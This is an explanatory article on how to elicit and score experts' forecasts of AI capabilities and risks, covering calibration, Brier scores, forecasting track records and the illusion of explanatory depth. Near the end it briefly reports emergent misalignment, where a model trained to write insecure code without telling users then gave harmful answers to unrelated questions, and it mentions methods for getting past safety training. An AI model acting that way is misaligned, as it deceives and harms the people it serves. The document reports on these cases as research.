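# How to Ask Experts for Calibrated Estimates of AI Capabilities and Risks

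## What experts are asked, and how their answers are scored

Expert elicitation is the practice of collecting estimates from people who know a subject well when a decision must be made before measurements are available. In artificial intelligence (AI), the people who commission it mostly want capability estimates or risk estimates. A capability estimate is a judgement of what a system can do now or will be able to do by some date. A risk estimate is a judgement of how probable or how large a harm involving AI is. The research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for both since 2016, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the answers from its 2024 round. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

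Anyone who acts on an expert's estimate has to decide how far to trust its stated confidence. That confidence is trustworthy if, for example, things the expert calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires questions whose answers can be verified, a rule for scoring the expert's estimates, and attention to which kind of mistake the score measures.

### One question in four forms

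In April and May 2026 LEAP panelists estimated how soon AI would handle long software tasks. They used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, then fits a curve that relates this length to an AI agent's chance of success. The agent's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve stands at 80%. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Someone who wants to know when it will reach eight hours could ask an expert in at least four ways:

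- **Probability:** How likely is it that some model has an 80% time horizon of eight hours or more by the end of 2028?
- **Date:** By what year do you see a 50% chance that some model gets there?
- **Range:** What are the lowest and highest values you expect for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2028, and how sure are you that the truth lies between them?
- **Rating:** From 1 to 10, how good will AI be at long software projects by the end of 2028?

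LEAP used the date form, and the median expert answered 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). LEAP also asked for a quantity, the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

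AI researchers give different forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for dates, even though both forms ask for points on the same curve, the expert's probability that the milestone has arrived, plotted against time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both forms, asking either how likely a milestone was within one, five and ten years or how many years would pass before its likelihood reached 10%, 50% and 90%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gave each form to a random half of 2,778 researchers and asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% point was 17 years away for researchers who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported such gaps in all its prediction questions, found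 no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate answers, and averaged the two. Averaging them is a convention, and it may well combine a better answer with a worse one.

Ratings are weak in a different way, because two experts who both answer "7" may have different outcomes in mind, and no measurement will show which of them was right. LEAP partly solves the first problem in its ratings of AI's impact by describing the levels. Level 8, for example, is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Panelists spread probabilities over the levels, and experts on average gave Level 8 a 35% chance by 2040. Someone will still have to judge in 2040 which level AI has reached.

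### Questions that an outcome will settle, and questions that it may not

Risk questions, like capability questions, sometimes have answers that forecasts can be checked against. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. One capability question asked for the best AI score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. One risk question asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

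So a risk question can have a clear answer, but here the answer was a company's classification of its own models, not an actual harm. Getting an answer also depended on the company keeping that classification. A companion question about persuasion was never answered because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

Other questions may never be resolved. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If no such outcome occurs, an expert who said 10% and one who said 1% can both claim to have been reasonable, and if one does occur, nobody will be scoring forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public about subjective experience in AI, using both the date form and the probability form. Reaching a forecast date would not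 settle that question, because there is no agreed test for subjective experience in a machine.

Forecasting researchers have two ways to deal with long-range questions that cannot be scored yet. The first is to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 short-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. This helps to the extent that people who forecast well three years ahead also forecast well eighty years ahead, which the 38 questions cannot establish.

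The second is to ask what a future panel will say. An early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through why a belief about the world and a belief about a panel come apart. Suppose an expert puts rapid progress at 23%. She thinks the panel would call it "rapid" with 90% probability if it really was, and with 20% probability if it was not. Her probability of a "rapid" verdict is then

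0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36,

well above what she believes about AI itself. The item LEAP actually used, on the share of panelists, adds another layer, and at least one superforecaster misread it. The institute corrected its wording but defended the format: a panel's vote is something it can score. titotal's remedy seems right, which is to ask for the expert's own probability first and for the panel's verdict separately.

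### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency of being right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. An expert can have either without the other. Take three invented forecasters who answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about AI, of which 10 turn out "yes":

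| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| B | 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| B | 10% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| C | 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but useless, because A gives every question the same probability. B distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones fairly well but is far too confident. C distinguishes them exactly as well as B does and states the right level of confidence.

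The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A second example uses events from the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. The outcomes are real, but the forecasters and benchmark thresholds are invented. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

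| Event by the end of 2025 | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score of 75% or more | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| SWE-bench Verified score of 85% or more | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| FrontierMath score of 50% or more | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
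| OpenAI raises its chemical-to-nuclear risk level to high | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.64 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.212** | | **0.296** |

The two forecasters are on the same side of 50% on all five questions, and both are on the wrong side twice. The bolder forecaster scores better on the three questions they both got right but loses far more on the other two, and scores worse overall than someone who answers 50% to every question.

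Squaring the errors gives experts an incentive to state what they believe. Suppose an expert privately believes that an event has probability *p* and considers stating *f*. Her expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², and its slope with respect to *f* is 2(*f* − *p*), so the score is lowest when she states her actual belief. Statisticians call such a rule proper. Without the squaring, an expert who believes 60% would do best to say 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* proposes the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, as a percentage. The cautious forecaster gets 54% and the bold one 46%, while always answering 50% gets 50%. When a reader objected that the square root spoils the incentive to be honest, the institute conceded the technical point. The index is fine for reporting results, but a survey that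 pays for accuracy should base payment on the Brier score itself.

A single Brier score does not reveal why a forecaster did badly. In the 20-question example A and B both score 0.25, A by knowing nothing and B by squandering real knowledge on excessive certainty, while C scores 0.21. A standard decomposition separates the parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate term

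Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share of "yes" outcomes. The base-rate term depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half of them resolve "yes". Calibration error minus discrimination plus the base-rate term is 0 − 0 + 0.25 for A, 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 for B, and 0 − 0.04 + 0.25 for C. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that such decompositions generally suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. AI surveys mix benchmark scores with company decisions and revenues over different horizons, so interpreting a calibration figure from one of them requires a careful look at the questions it covers.

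### Scoring ranges

For ranges, the equivalent check is the hit rate, the share of an expert's stated ranges that contain the true value. If an expert is 80% confident in each range, about 8 in 10 should contain it. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) distinguish the hit rate from accuracy, which is the distance of the best guess from the truth, and from informativeness, which is how narrow the ranges are. An expert can make a best guess very near the truth but give a range so narrow that it misses, while another expert's ranges can always contain the truth but be too wide to be informative.

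Hit rates are noisy when few questions have known answers, and *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) points out that most elicitation exercises have fewer than 20 such questions. With 10 independent questions, an expert whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated will get exactly 8 hits only 30% of the time, and 6 or fewer about 12% of the time. An expert whose stated 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time will still get 8 or more hits about 17% of the time. Ten resolved questions can therefore reveal extreme overconfidence, but not much else. Pooling many experts helps less than it seems to, because one surprising benchmark result can fall outside every expert's range.

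### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three mistakes that are all called "overconfidence." A remedy for one may have no effect on another.

*Overestimation* is thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A safety engineer overestimates if she expects her filter to stop 95 of 100 attacks and it stops 70. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. A forecaster does this if she believes her AI predictions beat most of the panel's when half the panel did better. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that one's answer is right. An expert is overprecise if she gives 90% ranges for twenty benchmark scores and only nine of the ranges contain the actual score.

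People can overestimate or underestimate both their own scores and their standing against others, depending on how hard the task is. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes and state a probability for each possible score, and paid them under a quadratic rule that made honest reporting the best strategy. Students averaged 0.71 correct answers on hard quizzes but believed they had 1.50, while on easy quizzes they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64. The explanation is that someone who expected a middling score, and has only a vague sense of how the quiz went, guesses a number between her expectation and her impression. She knows even less about how others did, so her guess about them is closer still to the middle. As a result, people tend to underrate themselves against others on hard tasks and overrate themselves on easy ones.

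Overprecision is more persistent. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. Changing how the question was asked affected how overprecise people were, but never made their ranges too wide. Overprecision is also the kind of overconfidence that matters most for AI estimates, because people who use a forecast rely on its stated certainty. Yet about 64% of the studies Moore and Healy counted examined overestimation, and only 31% examined overprecision. Many used single questions of the form "Is it A or B, and how sure are you?", which make it impossible to distinguish overestimation from overprecision. An AI question such as "Can this model write a working exploit, and how sure are you?" has the same problem.

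### Feeling that one understands, being sure, and being right

How well an expert feels she understands an AI system is different from how confident she is in a particular estimate about it, and both are different from the estimate's accuracy. A question format can therefore change how well experts feel they understand a system without making their estimates more accurate. For example, an engineer who builds coding agents might rate her understanding of them at 9 out of 10 and predict with 80% confidence that an agent will score between 55% and 69% on Cybench, when it actually scores 82%. If someone had first asked her to explain step by step how an agent finds a software flaw, she might have lowered her rating to 6, since people tend to rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something (the illusion of explanatory depth). But she could have kept the same range. Even if she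 had widened it by a few points, she would not have learned from the exercise that its midpoint of 62% was too low.

Evidence from other fields suggests that experts' self-ratings are often only weakly linked to the quality of their estimates. Hemming and colleagues cite research in many domains in which self-ratings, years of experience and peer recommendations did not correlate with the ability to apply knowledge to new cases and express it under uncertainty. None of this research was about AI, but it is a reason not to use self-ratings to judge how good an expert's estimates will be.

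### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

The engineer's range may have missed because it was too narrow, which is an error of width, or because it sat too low, along with everyone else's, which is an error of location. We can tell which from a group's ranges, but not from one missed range alone. The two panels below are invented, and each has five experts predicting the Cybench score that turned out to be 82%. The second panel's average equals the real survey's median forecast.

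| Panel | Best guesses (%) | Average | Hits at ±5 points | Hits at ±10 | Hits at ±15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 68, 76, 83, 90, 96 | 82.6 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Low | 54, 58, 62, 66, 70 | 62 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With ranges of 5 points either side, both panels look overconfident. If the scattered panel widened its ranges to 15 points either side, all of them would contain the true value. The low panel would need 28 points either side, and a forecast of "somewhere between 34% and 90%" is of little use to anyone planning cyber defences. If the low panel instead raised its guesses by 20 points, all five ranges would contain the true value with only 10 points either side. But the experts would need a reason to raise their guesses, such as seeing how fast earlier scores had been rising, and a request for wider ranges doesn't give them one. Averaging the guesses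 brings the scattered panel within a point of the true value but still leaves the low panel 20 points short.

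## How expert estimates of AI capabilities have erred

Between 2022 and 2026, most forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores, its progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. They overestimated AI in a few cases, most clearly when judging how much the coding tools of early 2025 sped up experienced programmers. These errors were in forecasters' central estimates, and wider ranges do little to correct them. There is less evidence on whether the ranges were too narrow or too wide, because checking this requires stated ranges as well as outcomes.

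### Forecasts that came out too low

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Its participants were superforecasters and domain experts, meaning people who work on one of the risks in question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI later achieved on four tests. The tests were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

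| What AI achieved | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The domain experts' greater accuracy on AI may come from expecting faster technological progress, rather than from understanding AI better. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on the tournament's climate questions, where this made them less accurate. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and domain experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount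 was 0.01 million. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. But "no change" would have been a very poor forecast on the AI questions, so the result reflects the mix of questions more than it shows how to forecast AI.

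The institute's LEAP panel made a similar error three years later. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

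A reader's comment on that post points out that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% means five solved problems and the median forecast of 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems and so many models, the best score also depends partly on luck. Experts could have allowed for this, since the question asked for the best score, but a gap of three problems is still a crude measure of how far they underrated AI's programming ability.

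LEAP's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon look low, though they have not yet been proven wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours, almost the same as the experts', and the public's was 3 hours. The value METR published in May had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two.

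Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared several groups of forecasters over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

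Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected 23% by the end of 2026. He gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which differs from the institute's 33%, perhaps because the problem set changes over time. Both figures are well above his forecast. Of his five formal forecasts, he counts three as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow.

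He names two mistakes. First, he often set his estimates halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Second, he failed to appreciate that, on a scale where progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both are mistakes about a trend, and an expert could make either without being overconfident.

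The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd, who had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, notes that formal validation could take several years, so the miss is not yet confirmed. The median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) fares better, giving a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. A solution in 2026 is compatible with that forecast, though it would surprise anyone who had placed most of the 60% in the 2030s.

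### One forecaster's record over two years

Group medians do not show whether any individual's range was reasonable. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, publishes her full ranges and later scores them. She came third out of 421 in the survey for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed.

In January 2026 she forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, what METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, and the longest so far was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The time horizon had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she went up to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

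Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but she did not take that number literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She put more weight on the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person over eight hours. The model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

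Her three January numbers roughly fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives a time horizon above 100 hours about a 1% chance. By March, that outcome had become her central expectation, which suggests that her January range was too narrow as well as too low. There are two reasons not to read too much into this. A calibrated forecaster should see outcomes above her 80th percentile one time in five, and METR may be unable to measure the final value with its current tasks.

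Her yes-or-no forecasts look better. In the same January post she listed five tasks she was about 80% sure AI would manage by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Of the easier tasks, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest IMO problem, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it still seemed unable to make a coherent four-minute video but on track to do so. AI had not managed four of the harder tasks, including planning a wedding for 100 guests. The fifth, a publishable mathematics paper, was ambiguous because AI had produced the mathematics but perhaps could not write it up well enough.

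Cotra concludes that milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities could still turn out almost exactly right, since she expected AI to complete four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by December. A forecaster can misjudge pace and still be well calibrated, and it takes the full year to tell whether probabilities like these were badly calibrated.

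The direction of her errors also changed. The forecasts for 2025 that she registered in December 2024 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Lowering her 2026 forecasts in response would have made them less accurate.

Other close observers also repeatedly underestimated new models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 was above them again. Someone who adjusts fully after the first surprise should find the next model disappointing about as often as impressive. Two surprises in a row are what we would expect from people who adjust too little, though they are only weak evidence of it.

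### Forecasts that came out too high

The best-known error in the other direction comes from METR's randomised trial of early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in code they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their completion times by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside forecasters were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

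After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually slowed them down. They had just used the tools on their own work, so direct experience with a system does not guarantee a good estimate of its capabilities, at least when experts get no feedback on what they are estimating.

METR (2025) worried that people would read the slowdown as proof that AI tools are useless in general, and treating the result as permanent would also be a mistake. In the follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks these estimates may understate the speed-up, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI dropped out of the comparison. According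 to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the update, developers had come to rely on AI so much that they refused to work without it. The original forecast of a speed-up may therefore have been wrong only about timing, but anyone who had planned around it in early 2025 would have lost time.

Some scenarios and public predictions also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop up to superintelligence. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. For instance, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual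 figure was about $20 billion.

The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, and it depends heavily on that choice. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power. In October 2026 Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%. He adds that the scenario described the course of events its creators thought most likely, which came earlier than their median. Because such a scenario has no range, we can learn from events falling behind it that the forecast was too early, but not whether its creators' uncertainty was too narrow or too wide.

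Company leaders usually name dates. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, counts four of the five predictions it has settled as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the tracker deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably also the boldest, so one in five is not a fair success rate for company leaders. Todd's assessment is more favorable. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. When a leader gives a date without a probability and misses it, readers can't tell whether the leader was overconfident or was describing a long shot.

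### Predicting the result of an experiment

AI researchers also make much smaller predictions, about which method will work or what a trained model will do, and these can be checked quickly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked 25 experts which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a language model the team had trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time.

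This is a failure of discrimination. Telling such experts to be less confident could improve their calibration, since 50% would reflect what they know about most pairs, but it would not help anyone choose between the ideas. The test is also hard, because both ideas in each pair had made it into a paper and the experts got no credit for recognising hopeless ones.

A second case is "emergent misalignment". In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, cite a survey of experts, taken before the finding was published, in which the result was highly unexpected. Researchers have little reason to run such a survey about results that everyone would predict, so we cannot use it to estimate how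 often experts misjudge experiments in general. It does show that a group of specialists can miss a large effect in systems they work with every day.

### When ten misses count as one

Suppose a panel's median forecasts on ten benchmarks all turn out too low. If the errors were independent and each median was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, and we could be confident that the panel was biased. But if a single new training method raised all ten scores, the panel missed one development, and the chance of ten low forecasts could be as high as 1 in 2.

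Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If the errors on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of ρ, the average error is about as informative as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8 independent ones. A hundred questions are worth 2.0. Adding benchmarks to a survey therefore does very little to establish whether experts are biased, however useful the extra answers may be for other purposes.

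The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament show how much correlation between questions matters. If a forecaster is calibrated, the probability she gave to a result at least as good as the actual one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The superforecasters' average for this probability was 9.7%. If we treat them as one calibrated forecaster, the chance of an average that low is about 1 in 1,000 if the four questions are independent, and about 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. For the domain experts, whose average was 24.6%, the chances are about 1 in 25 and 1 in 4. For each group, the true chance presumably lies between the two figures.

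There are good reasons to expect strong dependence. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated across models, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Todd attributes most of his early misses to one cause, the persistence of the faster trend. But the dependence is not total, since the median in the 2025 survey was too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, even though both involve a lot of programming.

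Forecasts from separate periods are better evidence than forecasts on separate benchmarks. Forecasts from 2022 were too low. Those for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but they came from unusually bullish people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Forecasts made in late 2025 and early 2026 again look too low. Two low periods out of three are reason to be suspicious of a low median, but they don't justify adding a fixed amount to every expert's estimate.

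### What stated ranges show about width

Respondents to the 2025 survey could add ranges to their forecasts that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 111 and 149 people gave a valid range for each question, and Epoch AI reports how many of the ranges did contain it:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
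| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer-use tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The average hit rate is 77%, close to the 80% that respondents claimed and far better than the hit rates in the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed. These results aren't enough to conclude that AI forecasters are free of overprecision. Giving a range was optional, and people who gave one may be more careful than the rest. The 906 ranges also concern only seven outcomes. The OSWorld outcome was originally 66.3%, so its hit rate may be based on that earlier figure.

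Revenue and Cybench had the lowest hit rates, and the median forecast for each was also well below the outcome. When best guesses are that far off, ranges of ordinary width often miss. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost perfect, yet nearly a quarter of the ranges missed because they were too narrow for how far the individual experts' best guesses were from the truth.

LEAP gives another reason to think that individual ranges are often too narrow. Murphy and colleagues find that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation in forecasts. If "variation" here means variance, a typical expert's distribution is only about 70% as wide as the panel's combined one. An expert who trusted her own judgement no more than her colleagues' would have to widen her range by about 40% to match the panel's.

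Widening would have helped less with the revenue question, because part of that error came from the question itself. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, based on OpenAI's revenue from August. A better figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same growth to the better figure gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap arose because revenue actually grew to about 4.8 times the better figure. Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, at first suspected that she had confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but then realised that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure.

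## The illusion of explanatory depth

Experts might be more careful in judging what an AI system can do if they first had to explain how it does it. This idea is based on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Psychologists have found the illusion with zippers, earthquakes, public policies and historical events, and one team found it with an AI model. They still disagree about its cause, and recent experiments cast doubt on the usual explanation, which is that people discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something.

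### The original procedure

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the illusion in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Later descriptions of their procedure appear in Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and in a manuscript by Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. It ran as follows:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. The training used a crossbow, with words and pictures showing how much someone at level 1, level 4 and level 7 could explain about it.
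2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, connecting the steps into a causal chain.
4. They answered a diagnostic question that requires knowledge of the mechanism. For a zipper, such a question might be why the same slider can both close it and open it.
5. They read an expert's explanation.
6. They rated their understanding again on the same scale. In Wilson's description, they also did this immediately after writing each explanation.

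The training matters because "understand" is a vague word. Without the crossbow example, someone could rate her understanding of zippers a 6 because she has never failed to close one. The diagnostic question and the expert's explanation give participants something to compare their own account with. Many later experiments leave out both, so any drop in their ratings comes from the attempt to explain, or merely from being asked twice.

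People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49, a drop of about half a standard deviation, for two of the original experiments. In their own experiment, 255 Colombian students rated their understanding of eight events in their country's history, and each then explained one of them. Ratings of the explained event fell by 0.99 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.17). The drop was much smaller when Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 online workers to explain a mechanical device. Their average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60.

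Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants that they would have to explain the items, to test whether people had at first been bluffing because they assumed nobody would check. The warning made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage from their paper that the blog Skeptophilia quotes.

### Mechanisms, facts, stories and procedures

People overrate themselves in many ways, so Rozenblit and Keil checked whether the illusion also occurred with other kinds of knowledge. They repeated the exercise with film plots, facts such as the names of capital cities, and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to the summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) found a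 similar pattern in second and fourth graders, who showed the illusion for devices but not for procedures.

One likely reason is that people can check whether they know a fact more easily than whether they can explain something. A person asked how well she knows the capital of Brazil can try to recall it before she answers. To check whether she can explain how a helicopter flies, she would have to compose the explanation, and few people do that in the seconds it takes to choose a rating. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) also attributes the illusion to properties specific to explanatory understanding.

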